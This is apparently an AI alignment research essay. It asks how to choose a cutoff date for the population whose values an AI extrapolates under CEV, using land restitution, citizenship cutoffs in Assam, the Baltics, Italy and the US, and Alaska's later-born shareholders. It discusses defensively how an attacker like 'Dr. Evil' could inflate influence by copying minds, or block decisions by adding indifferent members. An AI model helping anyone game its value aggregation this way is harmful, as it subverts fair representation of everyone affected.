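South Africa's constitution gives people a right to restitution, or another fair remedy, if they lost property after 19 June 1913 because of racially discriminatory laws or practices. The Natives Land Act, which barred black South Africans from buying land in most of the country, took effect that day. The interim constitution of 1993, which the Land Claims Court quotes, had already let Parliament choose a cutoff date, provided it was no earlier than 19 June 1913.

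Albie Sachs, who negotiated for the African National Congress (ANC) and later became a Constitutional Court judge, explains the choice of 1913 in the Tambo Foundation's *Oliver's Dream part II*. The ANC and its advisers held workshops on land in the early 1990s. They saw 1913 as the moment when dispossession became formal, nationwide and explicitly racial. After that, and especially after 1948, the government forced about 3.5 million people from their homes. Many had resisted as recently as the 1980s, so people knew who had lost which land.

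The date excludes the losses of the previous two and a half centuries, when Dutch settlers and then the British took most of the country by conquest, annexation and broken treaties. The excluded losses include the lands of the Khoisan, the first known inhabitants of much of the region, and the land the Xhosa lost in a hundred years of frontier wars. The Basotho lost large areas of what became the Free State, and someone at the workshops asked whether restitution would mean extending Lesotho's borders.

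Claims to this land would have been hard to prove, because the people who had lost it were dead, few title deeds existed, and family histories might favour whoever told them. But Sachs writes that the negotiators were more worried about what would happen if such claims succeeded. African communities had moved, fought, intermarried and changed allegiance for centuries, so any starting date would favour whoever held the land at the time. Traditional leaders, many of whom had worked with the apartheid government, might present themselves as the only true heirs, and farm workers and people who had grown up in the cities might get nothing. The apartheid government had tried to divide Africans into separate tribal homelands, and the ANC feared that ancestral claims would revive those divisions.

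They therefore planned two remedies. Victims of removals after 1913 could claim their own land or something equivalent. For earlier losses, the state would redistribute land to black South Africans in general, without tracing which land their ancestors had owned. Excluding older claims seems much harder to defend if redistribution fails. Sachs, writing more than two decades after apartheid ended, reports wide agreement that it had taken far too long.

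Critics object that settlers had already taken most of the land by 1913. Yanou (2006) argues that the limit favours South Africans of European descent and disappoints those who expected an ANC government to treat restitution as a human right. The economist Charles Simkins, in *Why 1913 should be kept as the cut-off date for land claims*, replies that the drawbacks of an earlier date would outweigh its benefits. The negotiators' worries about competing claims support him, but they are a better reason to avoid individual claims than to pay so little attention to the older losses.

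The date has not changed despite these objections. In 2013 President Jacob Zuma suggested exceptions for descendants of the Khoi and San, but Parliament never changed the constitution to allow them. More recently, according to The Common Sense's *Mashatile Rules Out Backdating of Land Claims Before 1913*, Deputy President Paul Mashatile told Parliament that the ministers responsible for land reform had not discussed moving the date. Changing the date requires a two-thirds vote in the National Assembly. A 2021 attempt to amend what the same section says about compensation failed to get that many votes.

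Parliament found it easier to change the deadline for filing claims. The original deadline was the end of 1998, and in 2014 an ordinary law reopened applications for five years. The Constitutional Court struck that law down in 2016 because Parliament had not consulted the public properly, but by then people had filed about 160,000 new claims.

South Africa's 1913 limit is more useful as evidence about keeping a cutoff date than about preventing a race to qualify. Changing it takes a two-thirds majority, and it has lasted more than thirty years, while Brazil's Congress can move its date with an ordinary law. A cutoff for the extrapolation base would probably last longer if it were as hard to change as South Africa's. The case can't show whether a past date prevents a race, because nobody can arrange to have lost a farm in 1950, although somebody might falsely claim to have lost one.

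Two countries are too few to be sure that the voting rule made the difference. The 1913 date benefits current landowners, who are wealthy and well organised, whereas in Brazil the organised interests mostly want the date to move. An AI's cutoff might have strong defenders at first, because it would include everyone alive, but their number would fall every year as members died.

Restitution also avoids inflation in a way that equal weighting cannot. If a family lost one farm, its descendants have a claim to one farm however many there are, so having more children only divides the land into smaller shares. The state can also pay money instead of returning the farm. It is much less clear what the organisers of an AI project could offer someone in place of a say in what the AI does.

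## What do citizenship cutoff dates show?

A citizenship law decides who has a say in a country's future, so it is a closer parallel to the extrapolation base than a law about land. Each new voter also slightly dilutes the others' votes. Estonia and Latvia set their cutoff dates half a century in the past, while a US order set one a month ahead.

### Assam: proving presence in 1971

Assam, in north-eastern India, borders Bangladesh, which was East Pakistan until 1971. So many people crossed the border after the partition of India in 1947 that Assamese activists feared losing control of their state. From 1979 they campaigned for the removal of everyone who had arrived since 1951. In August 1985 the Indian government agreed with them on a later cutoff date, and Parliament wrote that date into the Citizenship Act as section 6A.

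Supreme Court Observer's *Section 6A of the Citizenship Act* explains that the section divides the migrants into two groups. Those of Indian origin who arrived before 1 January 1966 became citizens outright. Those who arrived between then and 24 March 1971 had to register once officials detected them as foreigners, and they could not vote for ten years. People who came later could not use the section.

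The ten-year wait let India accept people without letting them swing the next election. The same wait would not work for an AI that extrapolates only once, because anyone whose weight began ten years later would have no influence on the result.

The government agreed to the 1971 date 14 years after it had passed, so nobody could respond by hurrying across the border. The date also marked the start of the Pakistani army's campaign against Bengali nationalists in East Pakistan, which began on the night of 25 March 1971, and millions of people fled to India. The Supreme Court of India found the date rational for this reason when it upheld section 6A by four votes to one on 17 October 2024. According to SCC Online's *In-depth analysis of Supreme Court's majority verdict on Section 6A*, the court regarded earlier arrivals as migrants of partition, whom India had treated generously, and later ones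 as migrants of war.

The people who challenged the section wanted a much earlier date. According to Supreme Court Observer, they argued that the Constitution already covered migrants from Pakistan and gave citizenship to those who had entered before 19 July 1948. The majority replied that the Constitution had settled only who was a citizen when it came into force, and that Parliament could admit others afterwards.

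The dissenting judge, J.B. Pardiwala, thought that section 6A had become unreasonable over time. A migrant from the second group could not volunteer to register and might wait decades for officials to detect him, while evidence of his arrival date disappeared. Pardiwala would have let people who had already registered keep their citizenship but closed the section to anyone new (Supreme Court of India, *In Re*, 2024).

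Proving who had met the cutoff caused far more trouble than choosing the date. In 2015 officials began updating Assam's National Register of Citizens, first drawn up in 1951. According to Al Jazeera's *India excludes nearly 2 million people from Assam citizen list*, applicants had to show that they or their ancestors had been in India before the 1971 date. They could use the 1951 register, an old electoral roll or a land deed. Anyone who relied on an ancestor also needed papers proving the relationship. If an applicant has a 95% chance of finding each of two required documents, and the chances are independent, she has only about a 90% chance of finding both.

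Many married women found the second step especially difficult. A woman who had left school early and moved to her husband's village might have no official document naming her father except a letter from the village council. More than four million people submitted such letters. The state's High Court rejected the letters in 2017, and the Supreme Court then allowed them only as supporting evidence that officials had to verify.

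About 33 million people applied. A draft in July 2018 left out more than four million of them, and 3,626,630 people filed claims against their exclusion, according to Firstpost's *Assam NRC final list released*. The final list of 31 August 2019 left out 1,906,657, including people who had filed no claim. Officials therefore reversed at least two million exclusions in 13 months, which suggests that the first round of checking was very unreliable.

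The second round also produced strange results. Jainul Biwi, 80, had been on the first draft. Siddique and Ramachandran report in *The punitive gap* that the final list left her out, although she had found her name in the 1951 register and on several electoral rolls. Ananta Kumar Malo, a member of the state legislature, told National Herald (*Sitting, former Assam MLAs flunk NRC test*) that he and his brother had filed the same data but only his brother was included.

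People on opposite sides of the dispute complained about the list. The Daily Star's *India leaves 1.9m off citizens' list* reports that Himanta Biswa Sarma, then the state's finance minister, said officials had refused the certificates of genuine refugees from before 1971. The organisation whose lawsuit had led to the update told DW's *Future uncertain for Assam's 'rejected' citizens* that other applicants had got in with fake certificates and invented family ties. People could buy false proof of ancestry, while an honest farmer who had lost his papers in a flood might not be able to afford replacements. Nobody knows how many of the 1.9 million people left out had arrived after the cutoff date.

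Much of the harm came from the burden of proof. Amnesty International objected that people had to prove their citizenship to special tribunals, although many poor Indians have no certified copies of their documents or can't get them in time. An AI that applied Assam's standard to the whole world, with the same 5.8% failure rate, would leave about 460 million people out of the base. Admitting them all without proof would reduce everyone else's weight by less than 6%, even if they were all impostors.

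The 1971 date has not ended the argument in Assam. In 2019 Parliament made citizenship available to members of six religions, not including Islam, who had come from Bangladesh, Pakistan or Afghanistan by the end of 2014. A Hindu and a Muslim who crossed the border together in 1990 therefore have different prospects, although the law does not apply in Assam's tribal areas. By late 2025 the central government had still not formally issued the register, so people left out of it could not begin the appeals they had expected in 2019.

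### Estonia and Latvia: a date from before the occupation

The Soviet Union occupied Estonia and Latvia in June 1940 and annexed them two months later. Over the next half-century, hundreds of thousands of people moved there from Russia and other Soviet republics, many of them to work in factories or serve in the armed forces. Before the war, about 88% of Estonia's people were ethnic Estonians and about three quarters of Latvia's were ethnic Latvians. By 1989 these shares had fallen to 62% and 52%.

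When Latvia and Estonia regained independence in 1991, their leaders held that the Soviet occupation had been illegal, so the old republics and their citizenship had never ceased to exist. In October 1991 Latvia's legislature restored the rights of everyone who had been a citizen on 17 June 1940, together with their descendants. Estonia brought back its pre-war citizenship law in February 1992, with much the same effect.

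In Estonia and Latvia, people who had settled during the Soviet period, and their children born there, had to apply for naturalisation and learn the language. This left nearly 500,000 people in Estonia, about a third of the population, and about 700,000 in Latvia without citizenship of the country they lived in. Lithuania, where far fewer people had settled, offered citizenship to almost all its permanent residents.

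This is the nearest historical parallel to a backdated defence against inflation. A foreign government had changed the population, and the legislatures chose a cutoff date from before the change began. The parallel is imperfect, because few of the factory workers who moved to Tallinn in 1965 did so to gain influence over a future Estonian parliament. But the cutoff applied regardless of motive, and it had a large effect. In September 1992 Estonia's restored citizens elected a 101-member parliament made up entirely of ethnic Estonians.

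The provision for descendants is harmless in a country where people have children at the usual rate, but organisers of an AI project could not safely copy it, because each descendant can receive a full membership. A citizen of 1940 with eight grandchildren could pass on eight memberships, and Dr. Evil could pass on a trillion by creating a trillion descendants.

Both countries later admitted many of the people they had left out, and roughly 150,000 have naturalised in each. Latvia at first let people apply only in stages, by age and place of birth, but voters approved ending the stages in October 1998. The same reform let non-citizens register their children born in Latvia since independence as citizens. Estonia passed a similar measure for children that December.

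Registration required parents to apply, and some never did, so thousands of children still grew up without citizenship. Estonia has automatically given newborns citizenship since 2016, and Latvia since 2020, if their parents have no other citizenship to pass on and have lived there long enough or hold non-citizen status. Parents can still choose another country's citizenship for the child.

By the mid-2020s, people without any citizenship made up about 4% to 5% of Estonia's population, and non-citizens about 9% of Latvia's. Naturalisation explains only part of the fall in their numbers, since many others died, emigrated or became Russian citizens. Those who remain in Estonia had been able to vote in local elections since the 1990s, but a constitutional amendment of March 2025 made the October 2025 local elections the last in which they could vote.

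### Italy: the night before the announcement

From 1865, Italians passed citizenship on to their children with no limit on the number of generations, at first mainly through fathers. More than 16.5 million people emigrated between 1876 and 1925, and the government estimates that over 60 million people now descend from Italian emigrants, slightly more than the population of Italy. The descendants' citizenship dated from birth, but they could not vote or get a passport until a consulate, a mayor or a court had recognised it.

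More and more people were claiming Italian citizenship. The number of registered citizens living abroad rose from 4.5 million in December 2013 to 6.4 million in December 2024, according to *Sentenza 63/2026* (Corte costituzionale, 2026), the Italian constitutional court's main ruling on the subject. Pending court cases about citizenship rose from 23,654 in 2022 to 61,628 in 2024, and one case could cover a whole family.

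The government's lawyers told the court that the new citizens were affecting Italian politics even when they did not vote. A referendum to repeal an Italian law is valid only if a majority of eligible voters take part, so every citizen in Buenos Aires who ignores it makes the threshold harder to reach. Similarly, if the AI required support from a fixed share of all members of its extrapolation base, an attacker could block a decision by adding minds that had no opinion on it.

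On 28 March 2025 the government issued a decree that treats people born abroad who hold another citizenship as never having become Italian. It applies even to those born before the decree. The exceptions, in the version that Parliament later approved, cover anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- They had applied to a consulate, mayor or court by 23:59 Rome time on 27 March, and the application succeeds under the old rules.
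- By the same minute, an office had given them an appointment to apply.
- A parent or grandparent has only Italian citizenship, or had only that at death.
- A parent had lived in Italy for at least two continuous years, after becoming a citizen and before the child's birth.

The deadline had thus passed before the government announced it, so nobody could respond in time. Eight Venezuelans missed it by a day when they filed their claim on 28 March 2025. They descended from a man born in Turin in 1837, and a court in Rome had recognised some of his other descendants as citizens in 2023.

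### Why Italy gave no warning

The decree's preamble (Governo italiano, 2025) says the government wanted to prevent an exceptional and uncontrolled influx of applications while Parliament considered a wider reform. A dossier from the Senato della Repubblica refers to a rush to the counters. The government's lawyers later told the constitutional court that giving all 60 million descendants a deadline would itself have made unimaginable numbers of them apply.

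This prediction is plausible. An application cost far less than having a child, and 60 million people could have made one. Even if only 2% had applied, the consulates and courts would have received 1.2 million applicants. But the government never tested the prediction, and a short window with a cap on applications might have been fairer. Many descendants had already spent thousands of dollars on family research and legal fees, according to CP24's *The global battle for Italian citizenship rights just got a potential lifeline* (2026).

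There were signs that the change was coming. Members of Parliament had introduced bills to limit citizenship by descent in October 2024, and in December the government used its budget to start charging court fees for each applicant instead of each case. Descendants who followed Italian politics could have taken this as a reason to hurry. The government's lawyers argued that people should have expected a reform. As with any backdated cutoff, those who expected it and applied early got better treatment.

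A court in Turin sent the Venezuelans' case to the constitutional court, objecting that the decree secretly revoked a citizenship they had held from birth and that it was arbitrary to treat people differently for filing a day earlier. The Turin court contrasted Italy with Germany, which had applied a stricter citizenship rule only to people born after 1 January 2000. The opposition Democratic Party had also objected to the decree's retroactivity, in Deputati PD's *DL 36/2025* (2025), when the lower house approved the decree by 137 votes to 83.

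The constitutional court rejected the challenge in its judgment of 30 April 2026. It called the decree a textbook case of retroactivity, although the government had denied that it was retroactive at all. In its summary, the Corte costituzionale (2026) describes the decree as a bar on acquiring citizenship rather than a revocation, which did not affect anyone whom Italy had already recognised or who had applied in time.

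The court gave three main reasons for allowing this. A rule that affected only future births would not have reduced the existing pool of 60 million potential citizens. People who had never asked for recognition had never used the rights of a citizen, so they had less to lose than people who had used them. And the old law was unusually generous by European standards, which made some correction foreseeable.

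The first reason is strong if one accepts that citizens need a real connection with the country. The second is weaker, because under the old law the right never expired. Someone who waited was relying on that law just as much as someone who applied. *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis e diritto dell'Unione*, a commentary on the judgment, criticises the distinction between recognised and unrecognised citizens and the lack of individual examination or an effective transitional rule.

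The dispute has since moved to the European Union's Court of Justice, because Italian citizens are automatically EU citizens. On 23 July 2026 the constitutional court asked it whether EU law forbids such a bar (Corte costituzionale, *Rinvio pregiudiziale interpretativo alla Corte di giustizia in ordine alla preclusione originaria*, 2026). The constitutional court stood by its own view, but in April it had refused to ask the question. In *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis* (2026), the former judge Umberto Scotti wonders whether the court has changed its mind. Such references usually take more than a year, so the decree's exclusions remain in force for now but may not last.

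Corte costituzionale's *Ordinanza 147/2026* (2026) describes one of the cases behind the question. A court in Brescia recognised a Brazilian child's mother as an Italian citizen on 11 April 2025, but an Italian town refused to register the child's birth because the child was born abroad and met none of the exceptions. The deadline excluded the child even though the mother's claim could still succeed.

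Parliament softened the rule for children. If a parent is a citizen by birth, the parents can now obtain citizenship for a child by making a declaration within three years of the birth, or later if the child then lives in Italy for two years. Parliament also allowed declarations for some children born before the decree whose parents had applied in time. The government's lawyers explained that nobody could blame a minor for failing to apply.

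### The United States: thirty days' notice

The US government did give a warning when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 20 January 2025 to stop treating some children born in the country as citizens. Greenberg Traurig's *Supreme Court rejects effort to limit birthright citizenship* explains that the order excluded children unless at least one parent was a citizen or lawful permanent resident. The order applied only to births more than 30 days later, so the first babies affected would be those born on 20 February.

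Thirty days is long enough to reschedule a birth. If a baby was due on 12 March, doctors could deliver it three weeks early, at 37 weeks. A baby due later would have had to be born prematurely, at greater risk, to meet the cutoff.

Within days of the order, The Times of India reported that Indian couples in the US were asking for early caesareans. An obstetrician in New Jersey described an unusual number of requests, including one from a woman who was seven months pregnant, and a doctor in Texas said he had talked to 15 to 20 couples and warned them of the dangers. These anecdotes show that some parents considered the idea, but not whether any delivered early or how common such requests were across the country.

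National birth totals would be a poor test of whether many parents moved the date of birth. States that sued over the order estimated that it would affect about 150,000 births a year, or about 5,800 every two weeks. If 10% of those parents had moved the date, as in Australia in 2004, they would have shifted fewer than 600 births, out of about 140,000 nationally every two weeks. A researcher would need to look at the affected families separately, but US birth certificates record where the parents were born, not their immigration status.

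Parents also soon had less reason to hurry. Expectant parents, states and nonprofit organisations sued immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara*, and a federal judge blocked the order three days after Trump signed it. Several other judges also blocked it before 19 February. Anyone who had an early caesarean to meet the deadline therefore took a medical risk for a rule that never took effect.

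The uncertainty lasted another 16 months. On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block the order nationwide (Dwyer and Hutzler, 2025, *Supreme Court, in birthright citizenship case, limits judges' power*). The justices gave the government's opponents 30 days before enforcement could begin, which created a second deadline in late July. A judge in New Hampshire then blocked the order again, this time on behalf of all the children it would have affected.

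On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck the order down. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that children born in the US to parents who are there unlawfully or temporarily are citizens under the Fourteenth Amendment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*). Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the order was unlawful but relied on a federal statute instead of the Constitution (JURIST, 2026, *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, blocks Trump executive order in landmark ruling*). The difference matters for any later attempt because Congress can change a statute with an ordinary vote, while changing the Constitution requires two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states.

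### Warning, proof and later children

| Case | Warning before the cutoff | What people had to prove | Children born later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assam | None; the date was 14 years old | That they or a forebear had been in India by 24 March 1971 | Could qualify through a forebear |
| Estonia and Latvia | None; the date was 51 years old | That they or a forebear had been a citizen in June 1940 | Descendants of citizens qualified; others could apply at first, and most now qualify at birth |
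| Italy | None; the deadline had passed the night before | That they had applied or had an appointment, unless a family exception covered them | Mostly excluded if born abroad with another citizenship, but some parents can make a declaration |
| United States | 30 days | A parent's citizenship or permanent residence | Excluded without such a parent, until the courts intervened |

The amount of warning affected how people could try to cheat. In the US, parents could still change the fact that mattered, their child's date of birth. In Assam, nobody could change where a grandfather had lived in 1971, so cheating meant falsifying the evidence. An old date therefore makes false records more valuable and true ones harder to find. For an extrapolation base, this favours a date recent enough that most members are alive and the records are good, but before anybody could copy a mind.

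Italy's cutoff date differs from the others because it depended on what people had done by then, rather than on whether or where they had existed. The Venezuelans and their recognised relatives had all been alive for years, but only the relatives had gone to court in time. A government can defend this as a way to limit its paperwork, but an AI can't. A rule that required people to register for the base would exclude infants, uncontacted tribes and anybody who had not heard about the requirement.

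All these governments also based children's citizenship on their parents, because a country has to replace its citizens as they die. An AI that extrapolates only once has no such need. If its organisers still wanted to include later children, they could follow Estonia and Latvia, which admitted newborns under a separate rule and kept the 1940 date. That concession gave nothing to adults who had hoped for a later date.

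## Is it fair to leave out people born later, and is any past date neutral?

A cutoff date keeps out Dr. Evil's copies, but it also keeps out children who had no part in any scheme. The earlier the date, the more children it excludes. The United Nations estimates the world's population at about 8.3 billion in 2026, and its figures on births and deaths allow a rough count of the people alive at the end of that year whom each cutoff would exclude. Each cutoff here falls on 31 December.

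| Cutoff | Living people left out | Share of everyone alive |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 130 million | 1.6% |
| 2015 | 1.5 billion | 18% |
| 2004 | 2.9 billion | 35% |
| 1900 | Everyone | 100% |

The last known person born before 1901, Nabi Tajima of Japan, died in April 2018, so everyone in a 1900 base would now be dead. If members keep their places when they die, even a 2004 base would include more than a billion dead people and exclude nearly three billion living people. That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's reason for leaving out the dead, which is that they take no part in present politics.

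An early cutoff also excludes people in some regions much more than in others. More than half the people in Africa were born after 2004, compared with less than a quarter of Europeans. Africans make up about 19% of living people but would make up only about 14% of the living members of a 2004 base.

A 2025 cutoff does far less damage of this kind. A baby born in January 2026 will probably grow up to want much the same things as one born a month earlier, so leaving out a single year's births would hardly change what the AI concludes. The excluded children could still object that they had no say.

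### Would the members look after everyone else?

Yudkowsky defends a small base by arguing that its members can protect those outside it. If people would care about animals after long reflection, the AI will act on that concern without extrapolating any animals. The same should hold for children born later, whom most people care about much more than animals.

Yudkowsky's worry that including animals might be a permanent mistake isn't enough on its own to justify leaving them out. Arbital concedes that a similar worry about other people would justify a base made up only of the AI's builders. The case for excluding animals therefore depends mostly on the further point that mammals don't support the project and won't get angry if it ignores them.

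But that reason gets weaker with time when the excluded are human. Someone born in 2030 can't object when the organisers announce a cutoff in 2026, but if the AI runs in 2050, that person will be 20 and can protest or withdraw support like anybody else. The worry about a permanent mistake doesn't justify excluding them either, since hardly anyone doubts that children matter, and a child born in 2030 will have an ordinary human mind.

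Being cared about also gives a person less than having a say. In Arbital's account, someone who wants to protect animals may have to use part of their limited influence to do so, leaving less for other things. Parents of children born after the cutoff would be in the same position. If a couple's two children are born before the cutoff, the family has four people's influence. If both are born afterwards, the parents have to protect four people's interests with the influence of two.

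The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger worries about "tyrannies of the present", in which living people adopt policies that are radically unjust to future people. He also thinks it shouldn't matter morally whether someone is born just before or just after the AI runs. One reply is that the members' wishes already cover how future people should fare, which should be enough to prevent radical injustice even if the result is not perfectly fair.

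Another reply is that if Rome had survived and conquered the world, a base of Romans would still produce a very good utopia, though other people might dislike parts of it. But Romans kept slaves. They might have freed them after enough reflection, but a slave would have good reason to want a say instead of relying on that.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky takes a similar danger seriously. He imagines that 90% of people would, even after full reflection, be happy to own artificial people as slaves. If none of these artificial people have been built by the cutoff, they will all be later-born. The 10% who object might lose even under a rule that favours strong minorities. Yudkowsky suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the AI's contributors veto the result. After a veto, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everybody else if they had the power to. This safeguard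 still depends on people inside the base caring about minds outside it.

Artificial people would be safer if they were themselves included in the extrapolation base, but they are also the easiest members to manufacture. The case for excluding people with a cutoff date may therefore be strongest for the minds that most need a say.

### Can people object to a rule that helped create them?

In a 2007 paper on who should get to vote, the political philosopher Robert Goodin points out that people can't settle the question by voting, because somebody first has to decide who may vote. A natural alternative is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects, but who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin concludes that the principle only makes sense if it covers everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everybody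 a vote on nearly everything.

An AI that carries out CEV could affect everyone who ever lives after it, so Goodin's principle gives later-born people a strong claim to be included. A child born in 2030 has more of the future at stake than a man of 90, unless the AI can extend his life. But the AI's decision also affects any copies that Dr. Evil is running, so the principle supports their claims too. It therefore can't show how to include the children without rewarding Dr. Evil.

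The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty, known as the non-identity problem. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if the parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Major public decisions affect when people meet and conceive and, over time, who exists. Suppose a government uses up most of a country's resources, and people there in 2200 have hard lives that are still worth living. Under another policy those people would never have been born, so it is difficult to say that the government made them worse off.

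The non-identity problem weakens the complaints of people born after the AI acts. Someone born in 2100 will probably owe their existence to whatever the AI did, so they can't say that a different base would have been better for them. CEV also could not have included them directly, because nobody knew who they would be.

Only people born between the cutoff and the application lose a place because of a cutoff date. If the organisers announce in 2045 that the cutoff fell in 2026, a woman born in 2030 would have existed whatever date they chose, so the non-identity problem doesn't affect her complaint. If they announced the rule in 2026, the news might have changed when her parents conceived. In that case she can't say that a different announcement would have been better for her, but she can still ask the organisers in 2045 to include her, because changing the rule then would not undo her birth.

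Some complaints don't depend on being worse off. Suppose a woman is born into slavery, and her parents met only because a slave trader sold them to the same plantation. She wouldn't exist without slavery, but she can still object to being a slave. A person who objects to living under an authority that refused to consult her has a milder complaint of the same kind.

### Alaska's later-born

Alaska has more than fifty years' experience with a cutoff that gave shares only to people already alive. After oil was discovered on the state's North Slope in the late 1960s, companies wanted to build a pipeline across land that indigenous peoples claimed, as Blair explains in *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* (2016). The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act extinguished those claims in exchange for land and $962.5 million (U.S. Code), which went to 13 new regional corporations and more than 200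 village corporations, with Alaska Natives as the shareholders.

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act became law on 18 December 1971. According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs (1973), a person had to be a US citizen with at least one quarter Native ancestry, born on or before that day, to qualify for shares. Each person on the roll received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most could also own shares in a village corporation. The cutoff left no time to have extra children for the shares after the act became law, though there is little reason to think anybody would have done so.

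People born later became known as "afterborns". Cathy Brown of the *Juneau Empire* described a brother and sister in their twenties, Darrell and Carrie Berntsen. Darrell had received $6,000 in dividends that year from his Native corporations. Carrie, three years younger, had received nothing and couldn't attend the corporations' meetings or vote for their boards.

People born after the cutoff can inherit shares, but often only a few. Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes Justin Gatten, a 37-year-old father of four in Utqiagvik. He had 10 shares from his mother in the local village corporation, which owns much of the empty land around the town. Original shareholders could get a plot for a house from the corporation, but he didn't qualify, so his family rented an old metal hut.

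Even a tiny holding can be worth having for the vote. Hallie Bissett, who ran the association of village corporations, inherited three shares in her regional corporation. They sometimes paid her only $20 a quarter, but owning them allowed her to win a seat on its board.

### Who let the afterborns in?

Congress changed the law in 1988. According to the U.S. Code, it had found that each corporation's shareholders should be able to decide whether Natives born after the cutoff would take part. In 2006 it passed *Public Law 109–179* to help shareholders consider proposals to include these later-born Natives.

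Arctic Slope Regional Corporation was the first corporation to admit descendants, after a vote in 1989, according to Alaska Business' *Alaska Native*. By the end of 2021, six of the 12 large regional corporations had done so, but only about half a dozen of more than 150 village corporations. Bristol Bay Native Corporation (BBNC) voted to admit descendants in 2025. Bering Straits Native Corporation (BSNC) held a vote that August and then began working out the details of enrolment, according to BSNC's *Shareholder Resolution*. Published totals conflict, with Alaska Business calling BBNC the seventh regional corporation to open its rolls and Alaska Business' *A Tradition* giving a total of nine.

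The terms vary a good deal:

| Corporation | What later-born descendants receive | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sealaska (regional) | Shares from the age of 18, which end at death | Elders received 100 extra shares without votes |
| Doyon (regional) | 30 shares at birth and 70 more at 18 | |
| Kuukpik (village) | 50 shares, then five more a year for ten years | |
| Choggiung (village) | A separate class of shares for life | Also open to people who missed the 1973 enrolment deadline |

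Under federal law, newcomers can't receive more than 100 shares each. A corporation may give them shares with limited voting rights or none, and they receive part of certain distributions only if the existing shareholders separately agree. A descendant can therefore become a shareholder without an equal vote or dividend. At Sealaska, according to Native News Online, original shares pay more than descendants' shares because of a formula for dividing natural-resource earnings among the regional corporations.

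Changing the rule also created a new group of excluded people. Sealaska dropped its requirement of one quarter Native ancestry for later-born descendants, and expected this to make about 15,000 more people eligible over 20 years. But Sealaska's *Life Estate Enrollment* explains that federal law still doesn't let it issue these shares to people born before the cutoff who have less than a quarter Native ancestry. A woman with one eighth Native ancestry who was born in 1970 can't qualify, although her brother born in 1973 can. People in her position can get shares only by gift or inheritance.

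The main objection to admitting descendants is dilution. Afognak, a village corporation, was paying about $20,000 a year to holders of 100 shares when Alaska Public Media reported on it. Doubling the number of equal shares without raising the total payout would cut that to $10,000. Gerad Godfrey, an Afognak shareholder born in 1972, had resented his older siblings' dividends as a boy, but he opposed issuing new shares. He argued that the original shareholders had built the business by giving up early payments. Gatten was grateful for such sacrifices but thought everyone should get a share of the result.

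Admitting new shareholders doesn't have to lower dividends if profits grow. BBNC told its shareholders that it aimed not to reduce current dividends, and Arctic Slope paid the largest combined dividend in its history in 2023, 34 years after its vote. But if the number of equal votes doubles, each existing voter's share halves, however well the corporation does. Membership in an extrapolation base is like a vote, so the organisers can't promise existing members that admitting others won't reduce their influence.

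Alaska also offers some evidence about how well members protect people outside the base. The original shareholders included the afterborns' parents and grandparents, and many corporations offered descendants jobs and scholarships. But sharing control took much longer. Shareholders in Gatten's village corporation recommended new shares in 2017, and four years later its board was still studying the question. BBNC (2024) says surveys show original shareholders becoming more receptive, partly because they are getting older.

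Yudkowsky could reply that Alaska's shareholders were ordinary people with bills to pay, that some small corporations couldn't afford the lawyers and actuaries they needed, and that extrapolated people might be more generous. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the AI can correctly predict a change of heart that took many real shareholders decades.

If the organisers want to give later-born children some weight without rewarding large families, they could copy Alaska's rule on inheritance instead of issuing new shares. Parents would divide their own weight equally with any children born after the cutoff, just as copies share their original's membership. A family would then gain no extra weight by having more children. But a couple's only child would have two thirds of a full membership, while each of eight children would have one fifth.

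### Why not go back to 1900?

Fairness to people born later favours a recent cutoff, but fairness between groups might seem to favour an older one. In 2010, a commenter on the Dr. Evil story considered using the population of 2000, but that would reward groups that had grown quickly over the previous century, so perhaps 1900 would be fairer. Other groups had grown before 1900, however, and the commenter asked how far back to go. If those groups can keep their gains, it isn't obvious why Dr. Evil's gains are less legitimate.

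Gunnar_Zarncke's test of intent suggests how far back the organisers would need to look. The Romans who destroyed Carthage in 146 BC were not trying to hack CEV, and nobody could have tried before the idea existed. Yudkowsky describes his paper as current in May 2004, so under this test the organisers could accept almost every change in population before then without judging two thousand years of wars and migrations.

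However, Zarncke's test is designed to catch attacks on the procedure, not the worst injustices, so it can exclude someone over a fairly harmless motive while disregarding some terrible ones. The AI ignores a child whose parents had it partly for an extra vote, but accepts the population that remains after an army massacres a people out of hatred.

Zarncke's broader rule, under which the AI would ignore any deliberate change in numbers, avoids this problem but causes others. In 1966 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu banned most abortions because he wanted a larger population, and births nearly doubled the following year. Many of those children are now in their late fifties. The AI would have to decide which of them wouldn't have existed without the ban and leave those people out. To ignore the effect of China's one-child policy, it would have to add people who were never born.

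Intent also becomes harder to use as a reason for excluding people as time passes. Suppose a movement has a million extra babies in 2030 to gain weight in the base, but the AI doesn't run until 2130. By then the babies may have millions of descendants, most of whom have never heard of the movement. Excluding these descendants would punish them for a great-grandparent's motive, but the plan would succeed if they were included, at least if the movement's values had survived. Most people feel differently about a conquest two thousand years ago and one last year, partly because nobody alive took part in the older one. The passage of time doesn't excuse Dr. Evil's copies in the same way, because they are the same man who made the plan.

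A better answer to the commenter is based on deterrence. Dr. Evil makes copies because he expects them to count, so he has less reason to make them if he believes they won't. Nobody in 1920 had children to influence CEV, so excluding the people born then would take away their places without having deterred anyone. The organisers can therefore treat Dr. Evil's gains differently from earlier ones without claiming that the earlier ones were just.

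If the purpose is deterrence, the organisers should choose the latest date that still prevents inflation. Moving the cutoff from the end of 2004 to the end of 2025 would admit about 2.8 billion living people. The earlier date would prevent very little additional inflation, since nobody can yet copy a mind. Even if 10,000 people have had an extra child since 2004 to influence CEV, which is probably a great overestimate, those children would make up about 0.0001% of the world's population.

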